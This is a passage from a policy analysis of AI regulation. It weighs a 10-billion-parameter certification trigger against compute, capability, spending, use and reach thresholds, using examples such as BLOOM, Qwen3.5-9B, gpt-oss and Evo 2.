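| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 7 million | Only solves puzzles | Missed | Yes |

The line gives the right result for three of these models and the wrong result for three. The table deliberately includes hard cases, so this split does not show the line's overall error rate.

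The clearest comparison is between BLOOM, which the line would catch, and Qwen3.5-9B, which it would miss. Hundreds of researchers worked on BLOOM, and training took three and a half months on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) describes the model's performance as competitive with other large models of the time. But in 2023 Shijie Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg measured its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, at about 39 per cent. Llama 3 8B, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, later scored 66.6 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B is far better than Llama 3 8B.

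It is debatable whether Qwen3.5-9B is dangerous enough to need a certificate, but whatever level of general ability legislators consider dangerous, they could not sensibly examine BLOOM and ignore Qwen3.5-9B. Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones even when both are recent. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters outscored a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion on the same 18 tasks, although the larger model used only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

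Examining gpt-oss-20b might not reveal much danger either. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the larger gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" risk level even after the company tried to fine-tune it for biology and hacking. That result may not apply to the smaller model, because outside tests disagree about which of the two is more capable. Qwen's figures put the larger model ahead, while *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found that it consistently did worse.

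### Small specialised models

The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA sequences, the way a language model is trained on text. To make misuse harder, they left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. The 10-billion line would require a certificate for the larger version and exempt the smaller one, although both were trained on the same kind of data and anyone can download either.

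A 10-billion-parameter line would miss some models that can design working viruses. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues fine-tuned Evo models with 7 billion parameters and used them to design viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and the team had the skills and equipment to build and test them, but a regulator worried about biological design would still want to know about the models they used.

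The line would catch EDEN, a closed biological model with 28 billion parameters that *LLM Timeline* dates to January 2026. To cover biological models consistently, legislators would need either a separate, lower threshold for them or a test based on what a model can do. Biden's executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, based on training compute.

Most small specialised models are harmless, and the Tiny Recursive Model is one example. It solves coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI test by drafting an answer and improving it up to 16 times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first edition of the test and 8 per cent in the harder second edition. Exempting it is correct because it cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

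However, its predecessor, with 27 million parameters, had already beaten many commercial language models on the first edition, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). A very small model can therefore do better than a large general one at a single task. If that task were designing toxic molecules, as in the MegaSyn experiment, a 10-billion-parameter threshold would miss the model.

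### How many models would need certificates?

Epoch AI's database contained more than 3,700 models by late November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. It goes back to the 1950s and leaves out many minor models. Its figures can also be too rough to show which side of a 10-billion-parameter line a model falls on. Even a record that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, so a model listed at 10 billion parameters could have between 3.3 billion and 30 billion. The true range is often narrower, because the label reflects whichever figure is least certain among parameters, training data and compute.

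Epoch AI defines "large-scale" models by training compute, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Most of the recent models above the parameter line would exceed it. An early edition of Epoch's list had 81 large-scale models. By July 2025, Epoch had identified at least 201, with another 126 possible, according to the technology site The Stack. These figures are only a rough guide to how many models the parameter line would catch, since they include some heavily trained small models and omit some lightly trained large ones.

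A wider count in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) includes about 1,500 of the main open language models, with each published variant counted separately. In Alibaba's original Qwen3 family, four of the eight sizes are above 10 billion parameters. If between a third and a half of the 1,500 models are above that line, a certification law would cover 500 to 750 open language models. Closed models, and open models for images, video and biology, would add to that total.

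Legislators could require certificates only for new models. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases on Hugging Face in 29 days of June and July 2026. At that rate there would be about 190 a year, and if half had more than 10 billion parameters, about 95 would need certificates. The true number is probably higher. Willison listed nine open models from Chinese companies in July 2025 alone, all with at least 30 billion parameters.

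The count rises much further if it includes derivatives, which are models made by changing an existing one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, each starting from an original model. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), the platform had 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, or about 2,500 more each day.

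Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives, and users added 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. There is no published breakdown by size. If only a tenth of the new derivatives had more than 10 billion parameters, they would still lead to about 7,000 certification applications a year.

Nobody has certified models on anything like this scale. The US testing institute, CAISI, had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. Suppose that examining one model takes five specialists two months, or ten months of work altogether:

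| Models to examine | Work needed |
|---|---|
| 100 new original models a year | About 83 full-time examiners |
| 500 to 750 existing open models | About 420 to 625 years of one person's work |
| 7,000 new Qwen derivatives a year | About 5,800 full-time examiners |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time specialists, so a well-funded certifier could probably handle new original models and work through the existing ones over several years, but it could not examine derivatives in the same depth.

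Most derivatives may not need a full examination. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that much of the reuse on Hugging Face consists of converting models into compressed versions that need less memory. A law could exempt these versions, but compression can change a model's behaviour, and theCUBE Research advises companies to test compressed versions separately.

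The proportions also vary between models. In January 2026, one small Qwen model had 234 fine-tuned versions, 10 adapters, 2 merges with other models and 26 compressed copies, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). For that model, exempting compressed copies would remove fewer than a tenth of the applications. Exempting fine-tuned versions would remove most applications, but it would let someone strip out a certified model's safety training and publish the result without certification.

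Another option is to exempt models that hardly anyone uses. About 86 per cent of Hugging Face models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research, so this exemption would reduce the workload a lot. However, a terrorist would need only one copy of an exempt model to misuse it.

Most downloads are of models below the line. Lambert and Brand found that language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked. *State of Open Models in 2026* gives a higher share, 83 per cent, for models below 1 billion parameters, because it includes the small models that search engines use to compare texts. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the mean size of a downloaded model was 20 billion parameters but the median was 406 million, because a few huge models raise the mean. These numbers partly reflect software that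 repeatedly downloads the same small model for automatic tests, so they overstate how many people use small models.

Forecasting how many models will be covered matters even for a much higher threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that governments that underestimate the number may fail to build enough capacity. By the estimate above, a 10-billion-parameter line would already cover more models than that forecast.

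### What would count as a parameter?

Depending on how a law defines the count, gpt-oss-20b could have twice as many parameters as the limit or barely a third:

| What the law counts | Result for gpt-oss-20b | Certificate needed? |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 20.9 billion | Yes |
| All except the vocabulary tables | 19.8 billion | Yes |
| Parameters active for one token | 3.6 billion | No |
| File size, assuming two bytes per parameter | 6.9 billion | No |

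The choice between total and active parameters has the largest effect. Counting only active parameters would exempt gpt-oss-20b, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters at a time. It would also exempt gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, on the main reasoning tests.

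*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends choosing thresholds that fit the purpose of the law. If the purpose is to find capable models, total parameter count is the better choice, since it predicts a model's factual knowledge more accurately and gives developers less room to avoid the rule. It is also the usual way to sort models by size, used by Lambert and Brand and by *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI does people's work. But a total count also catches sparse models that took little computation to train. Critics of the Center for AI Policy's licensing proposal complained about this.

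The law would also have to specify whether the vocabulary tables count. A language model has one table that turns incoming tokens into numbers and another that turns its final numbers back into a choice of token. In gpt-oss-20b the two contain 1.16 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Some models use a single table for both jobs, and the law should specify that a shared table counts once. OpenAI's count of active parameters includes the output table but not the input table, so the law would need to define "active parameters" too.

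Some models use the same parameters repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, runs a single network many times. Counting each stored parameter once is the simplest rule, but it would let a developer stay under the 10-billion line with a 9-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same layers four times. That model would do about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 36-billion-parameter model, though it would store less knowledge.

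The law should also count parameters regardless of how many bits each one takes up, because compression can store them less precisely without reducing their number. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-20b's parameters in 4.25 bits each, instead of the common 16, so the whole model takes up only 12.8 gibibytes (13.7 billion bytes). Anyone estimating its parameter count from that size, at the usual two bytes each, would get 6.9 billion. Pruning, however, deletes parameters, so it could bring a 12-billion-parameter model below the line.

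An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that someone trains and attaches to a finished model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which has about 16.8 million parameters, a typical adapter might consist of two tables of 4,096 by 16, with about 131,000 parameters between them, or less than 1 per cent of the original. If adapters count, a customer who attaches one to a model with 9.95 billion parameters might unknowingly push it over the line. If they do not, a developer could publish a model just below the line and put the rest of its parameters in a large adapter. A reasonable compromise would be to ignore adapters below, say, 1 per cent of the model's size. This would ease the counting problem, but small adapters could still be unsafe because they can remove safety training.

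Rules are hardest to write for several models that work as a single system. *NinaXander* (2026) describes joining two existing language models with different designs. Text goes through the early layers of one model, then a small adapter, then the later layers of the other. The published package runs as a single program and contains both models in full, but it uses only some of each model's layers. If each model had 6 billion parameters, the package would contain more than 12 billion, but the layers it used might total only about 6 billion.

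Adding up the parameters of every model in a package would stop a developer from splitting a large model into small pieces to avoid certification. It would also catch harmless products, such as a phone assistant that combines a speech recogniser, a translator and a chatbot. If the parts came from different companies, lawmakers would have to decide which company should apply for certification. The law would also have to cover a website that sends each question to one of 20 specialised models with 9 billion parameters each, because together they might do the work of one large mixture-of-experts model.

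### Designing below the line

Developers would probably design models to fit whichever count legislators choose. They could train a smaller model for longer, distil a large model into a small one, reuse layers or let the model look facts up in a database. Counting only active parameters would encourage mixture-of-experts designs. These are all ordinary techniques with good commercial uses, so a regulator could hardly ban them or prove that a developer had used them to avoid certification.

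For a model just above the line, avoidance can be very cheap. The imaginary university in the earlier cost comparison planned to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of about $144,000. The corrected loss formula from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts the same performance from a model with 9.9 billion parameters and about 3.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (9.9 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^12) = 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

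At the same price per operation, that costs about $190,000. The university would spend an extra $46,000 to avoid roughly $890,000 in certification costs, and its model would be cheaper to run.

Companies have responded to size thresholds in other industries too. In Japan, fuel-economy standards loosened in steps as a car's weight rose, so manufacturers could qualify for an easier standard by adding weight. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in a 2018 study that cars bunched just above the weights where the standard became easier. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 per cent of models heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms.

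French companies face more employment rules once they have 50 workers. In 2016 Luis Garicano and colleagues reported that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Later research using payroll records found much less bunching, which suggests that some firms had under-reported their size instead of staying small. A parameter threshold could lead developers to keep their models small or to under-report their size, especially where nobody outside the company can check the count.

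A regulator would find it hard to tell from model sizes alone whether developers were avoiding the law. Lambert and Brand found that, without any certification law, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for 33.8 per cent of downloads, more than any other size group. They attribute other common sizes, such as 32 and 70 billion, partly to the hardware people use. The regulator would need to look for an unusual increase just below 10 billion after the law took effect.

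Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that compute thresholds might lead developers to stop training early, which could leave models more prone to errors and bias. A parameter threshold would encourage longer training, because developers could use it to make up for a smaller model. That might produce better small models, which are the hardest to control once people have downloaded them to their laptops.

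Legislators could extend the trigger to small models made from large ones. New York's RAISE Act, which uses a compute threshold, also covers models distilled from models above that threshold, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out. A similar clause in a parameter-based law would catch a 9-billion-parameter model distilled from one with 100 billion. But it would cover thousands of harmless small models too, and the certifier would need training records to apply it. It would also miss a small model that its developer had trained for longer instead of distilling from a larger one.

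### Checking the count

Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model without running it. The files normally list the dimensions of every table of parameters, so a program can count the parameters by multiplying each table's dimensions and adding up the results. Hugging Face's public interface gives a total for models in a common file format, as a user explains in the forum thread *Sort models by parameter count*.

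A certifier should not rely on a model's name for its parameter count. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* took its parameter counts from the model files and found 4.7 billion in the Qwen3.5 model that Alibaba labels "4B". If Qwen3.5-9B exceeded the figure in its name by the same proportion, it would have about 10.6 billion parameters and need a certificate. The certifier would have to count its parameters before exempting it.

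Compressed files can also be miscounted, because some formats pack several parameters into one stored number, and a program that counts stored numbers gives too low a total. The certifier would have to know which format the developer used. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single label for compressed models on Hugging Face and had to search names and tags for terms such as "4bit". These problems are manageable, because a certifier with the files can always work out the original dimensions.

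Closed models are harder to classify because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. This hardly matters for the largest ones. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and even if that figure were 30 times too high, the model would still have 60 billion. The cheaper, faster models that the same companies sell could be on either side of the line.

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from how fast it answers, what it costs or how many obscure facts it knows. Speed and price also depend on the company's chips and profit margin, and they mostly reflect active parameters. Tests of factual knowledge indicate the total parameter count better, but they cannot reliably tell 9 billion from 11 billion. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out one internal dimension of several OpenAI models by sending them carefully chosen requests. That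 was not enough to calculate the full count, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the method harder to use.

To get a count precise enough to enforce the law, the certifier would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to inspect. An inspector could run a counting program on the developer's own computers and take away only the total and a digital fingerprint of the files, so the developer would not have to reveal the parameters. A company could show the inspector a 9-billion-parameter model and sell access to a larger one, so the inspector would also have to confirm that customers were using the same files, for example by making unannounced visits and comparing fingerprints.

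## Do other triggers work better?

Training compute is a better trigger than parameter count, mainly because a developer cannot stay under a compute threshold by training a small model for longer. Triggers based on compute or the developer's size still miss some capable small models. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but nobody can measure it until the model exists.

### What a trigger should do

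*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compared 11 quantities that a law could use to identify risky models. Its criteria, slightly adapted, give six requirements for a trigger. It should track risk. A developer should be able to measure it cheaply. The developer should also know its value before the danger arises, which means before training if the danger is theft or an accident inside the company. Outsiders should be able to check it. It should be hard to avoid without making the model less dangerous. It should also stay valid as technology changes, unlike the weight categories that aviation regulators dropped for small airplanes.

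If the law defines how to count parameters, parameter count does well on measurement and timing, because the developer chooses it before training. Anyone can check it for an open-weight model, but checking a closed model requires an inspector. It does badly on the other three criteria. Heim and Koessler rate its correlation with risk as low to medium, partly because a mixture-of-experts design can multiply the parameters, and pruning can remove them, without a matching change in what the model can do. Developers can also get around a size limit cheaply by training a smaller model for longer, and the size needed for a given ability has fallen quickly.

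### Training compute

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 in their frontier AI laws. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. Some recent models have been trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, and with that much data a dense model reaches the threshold at between 46 and 111 billion parameters. In practice, the European threshold applies to much larger models than a 10-billion-parameter threshold would.

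Training compute depends on both parameter count and the amount of training data, so it can correctly rank some models that parameter count misorders. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the more capable Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would cover Llama 3 8B and exempt GPT-3, which no parameter threshold could do.

Heim and Koessler consider compute the best first filter, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers budget for computing time in advance, so they can estimate the total before training starts. Cloud companies bill by the hours that chips run, so a regulator could check the total against billing records without seeing the model's design. If the training method stays the same, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. A high threshold also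 spares most universities and small companies. At an optimistic rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 cost $70 million.

They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk all the same. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk, but there are exceptions at every step. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be

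0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

The last step may well be weaker than 0.8, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked the purpose of the thresholds, which governments mostly use to require reports and tests. They also expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually.

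Later models support Hooker on that last point. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP, yet it scores far below Qwen3.5-9B on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.5-9B would have needed about 185 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold, set at that level, therefore covers GPT-4 but almost certainly not the stronger Qwen3.5-9B. Unlike parameter count, compute reflects how much text a developer used, but neither measure reflects better data or methods.

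Specialised models need a lower compute threshold, if compute works as a trigger for them at all. A model the size of Evo 2 7B would reach the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds make sense. There is little research on how biological tools improve with compute, and data quality matters more for them. They also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a useful threshold would cover many laboratories. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a regulator may struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model trained on a mixture of data.

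### Which computation should count?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and developers and their customers did it repeatedly, so including it would have changed the total little and required constant remeasurement.

That advice is out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that later training had grown to between 10 and 20 per cent of total training compute, because developers were using much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 afterwards. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model passes a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts both. New York's definition counts the original training run and, like California's, the developer's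 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model covered too? States could give different answers, so one state's law might cover a model that another's exempts.

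New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out. Even the original clause would have missed most small models. Distilling a 9-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, that costs about $160,000, or a thirtieth of the $5 million minimum.

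Computation at the time of use is the hardest to count. A reasoning model below the threshold may match a model above it by working for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. The AI Act's threshold doesn't count this computation, and neither did the one in Biden's order.

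*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include the computation people use to run it. The total across all users would make a poor trigger, though. A model with 10 billion parameters does about 2 × 10^10 operations for each token, so it would reach 10^25 operations after 500 trillion tokens. A harmless but popular chatbot might reach that total, while one attacker's use would be a tiny fraction of it.

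A limit on computation per answer would be closer to what matters. But as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes, whether a model crosses that kind of threshold depends on how someone uses it as well as on the model. The developer can't know how it will be used before release, and nobody can monitor its use on a private laptop. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a smaller one. It also suggests that extra computation may stop helping at some point, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it.

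### Keeping a threshold up to date

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes only 10^24 about two and a half years later, and a threshold set at 10^25 no longer covers it. The parameter count needed for a given test score seems to fall faster, by a factor of ten in just under a year, though researchers measured the two trends differently.

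Chips also get cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued for ten years, the cost of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $7 million to about $260,000. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

Given these trends, legislators could lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, but that would bring in even more small developers. Raising it to spare those developers would exempt more capable models.

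One proposed solution is effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms had become four times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations would count as 10^25. But the adjustment depends on which performance test the regulator chooses, and Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation until researchers agree on a method.

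A threshold could also follow the frontier automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. But companies do not always disclose that figure, and the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model. That would exempt older models even though they were no less dangerous than before.

Most legislators have instead chosen a fixed number and a way to review it. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must complete its first review by 1 January 2027 and repeat it every year, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the review is meant to deal with the growing number of models above the threshold. The department can only advise, according to a California State Assembly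 analysis, so changing the threshold will still take a new law.

Experts also disagree about where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposed treaties with numerical limits. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. The strictest would also regulate training above 10^22 FLOP, which a 10-billion-parameter model reaches after training on only about 170 billion tokens.

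### Measured capability

A law could require certification for any model that scores above a set level on tests of its ability to hack or help with biological weapons. In principle, this would cover a dangerous model with 8 billion parameters and exempt a harmless one with 800 billion.

Basing rules on capability has gained support in 2026. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules of this kind, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act also defines a frontier model by what it can do. The act would require developers to give the government access to their models, but would not make release depend on approval.

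A trigger based on testing a model's abilities may come too late, because the model could be stolen or used internally before the test. It is also circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. The trigger saves no work if every developer must run the full set of tests, and if a short test is used instead, a developer could train the model to do badly on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

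A trigger also needs a test that gives one definite result, which current tests often cannot do. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating. In Khan's assessment, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint says much more about overriding state laws than about how to measure capability or define thresholds.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a company's spending instead of measuring its models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Spending appears in a company's accounts and changes more slowly than its models do. The total is also the same whether the money goes into pre-training, reinforcement learning or a hundred small models that work together. A company might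 split itself up to stay below the limit, but bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that a split would be obvious.

Their regime would cover dangers that do not come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

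If company size triggered certification, though, a certifier would still need another test to decide which models to examine, because a company that spends $1 billion a year may release dozens, including translators and speech recognisers. Company size works better as a trigger for regular audits and disclosures.

Its more serious weakness is that it would miss small organisations with dangerous models. The non-profit Arc Institute, which helped develop Evo 2, would almost certainly fall below the $1 billion threshold. So would a start-up that distilled a large model's hacking ability into a small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

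Revenue is a worse trigger than spending, because a company can have a dangerous model before it has any customers. New York's original law defined a large developer partly by $100 million in total computing costs, but the amended version uses $500 million in annual revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The basic duties apply, regardless of revenue, to anyone who makes a model above 10^26 FLOP available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

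### Use and reach

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that the bill did not consider whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Rules for medical devices and hiring software start with how the product will be used. For harms that come from a particular use, that trigger works better than any measure of the model, because a tiny program can wrongly reject a job applicant as easily as a huge one.

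A trigger based on use can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The trigger still would not cover a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack, or a model that causes harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

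Reach, meaning the number of people or businesses that use a product, is easier to count. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under the AI Act, 10,000 registered business users are enough for the Commission to presume that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the European market. A fault in such a model could spread to thousands of products, so reach is a good guide to that kind of risk. But the developer learns the number only after release, and reach is a poor guide to risks such as a biological attack, which needs only one user.

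### Combining triggers

A law can require a model to meet every condition, which reduces false alarms, or any one of them, which reduces misses.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines the two methods. A developer falls under it if its models need more than 10^25 FLOP and it exceeds a limit for either AI revenue or AI research spending. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense later. Because the test applies to the developer, it can cover small models from large companies. If Alibaba met the test because of its biggest models, its regular risk reports would also have to cover Qwen3.5-9B, provided Alibaba offered that model to the public. The test would still not cover Evo 2, because the Arc Institute is too small.

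When a trigger has two conditions, one can gradually make the other irrelevant. The final version of SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so the cost condition was the stricter one. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted ever larger training runs, even as better algorithms made each run more productive.

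The AI Act relies on case-by-case exceptions in both directions. Heim and Koessler support letting providers above the threshold argue for an exemption, because compute is a rough guide. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This power is the Act's only way to catch a dangerous small model, and it works only if someone tests the model or reports a problem to the Commission. For an open-weight model, that may happen after thousands of people have downloaded it.

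### A filter or a verdict?

Heim and Koessler argue that the rougher the trigger, the lighter and more reversible its consequences should be. Passing a compute threshold can justify notifying the government, testing the model and taking temporary precautions. Better evidence, such as capability tests, should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds on similar grounds. A company wrongly required to register a model does some unnecessary paperwork, but lawmakers need to weigh costs and benefits much more carefully before restricting a model's release. Suppose a trigger catches 200 models and only ten are dangerous. Registering the other 190 at $10,000 each would cost developers $1.9 million. Fully assessing them at $890,000 each, the earlier estimate, would cost about $170 million.

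Mandatory certification falls between these cases, because a false alarm delays a harmless model without banning it. A quick screening stage would shorten the delay. Suppose 100 models cross the threshold each year, one examiner screens each in two weeks, and ten go on to a full examination that takes ten months of one examiner's time. The certifier would need about 12 full-time examiners, compared with about 83 if it fully examined all 100.

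Screening would also reduce the harm from parameter count's false alarms, but not from its misses. BLOOM's developers would lose two weeks instead of several months. Nobody would screen Qwen3.5-9B or Evo 2 7B, because both have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a filter does the most damage when it misses dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 1 billion would catch both, along with a large share of all the language models that people modify and publish. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably miss the same two models, but it would exempt large, weak models like BLOOM and be harder to avoid than a parameter threshold.

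Parameter count may still be useful when a developer will not disclose its training compute. An open-weight model's files show its size but not normally how many tokens the developer trained it on. If a foreign company published a dense model with 500 billion parameters and no training details, a regulator could assume 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could then require a certificate unless the company showed that the true figure was lower.

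The table below is based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 ratings, but gives parameter count and compute lower marks where distillation, reasoning models and the progress of small models have weakened them as triggers. Heim and Koessler did not rate company size, so its entries are based on the arguments above.

| Trigger | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Known in time | Outsiders can check | Hard to avoid | Stays valid |
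|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High, once defined | Yes, before training | High for open weights, low for closed models | Low | Low |
| Training compute | Medium for general-purpose models | Medium to high | Yes, as an estimate before training | High with cloud records, low from the model's files | Medium | Low to medium |
| Measured capability | Medium to high | Medium at best | Before release, but not before training | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
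| Developer's spending | Medium at the frontier, low elsewhere | High | Yes, before training | High with audited accounts | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Intended use | High for some harms, low for misuse | Medium | Usually before sale | Medium | Medium | High |
| Number of users | High for widespread faults, low for rare attacks | High | No, only after release | Medium | High | Low |
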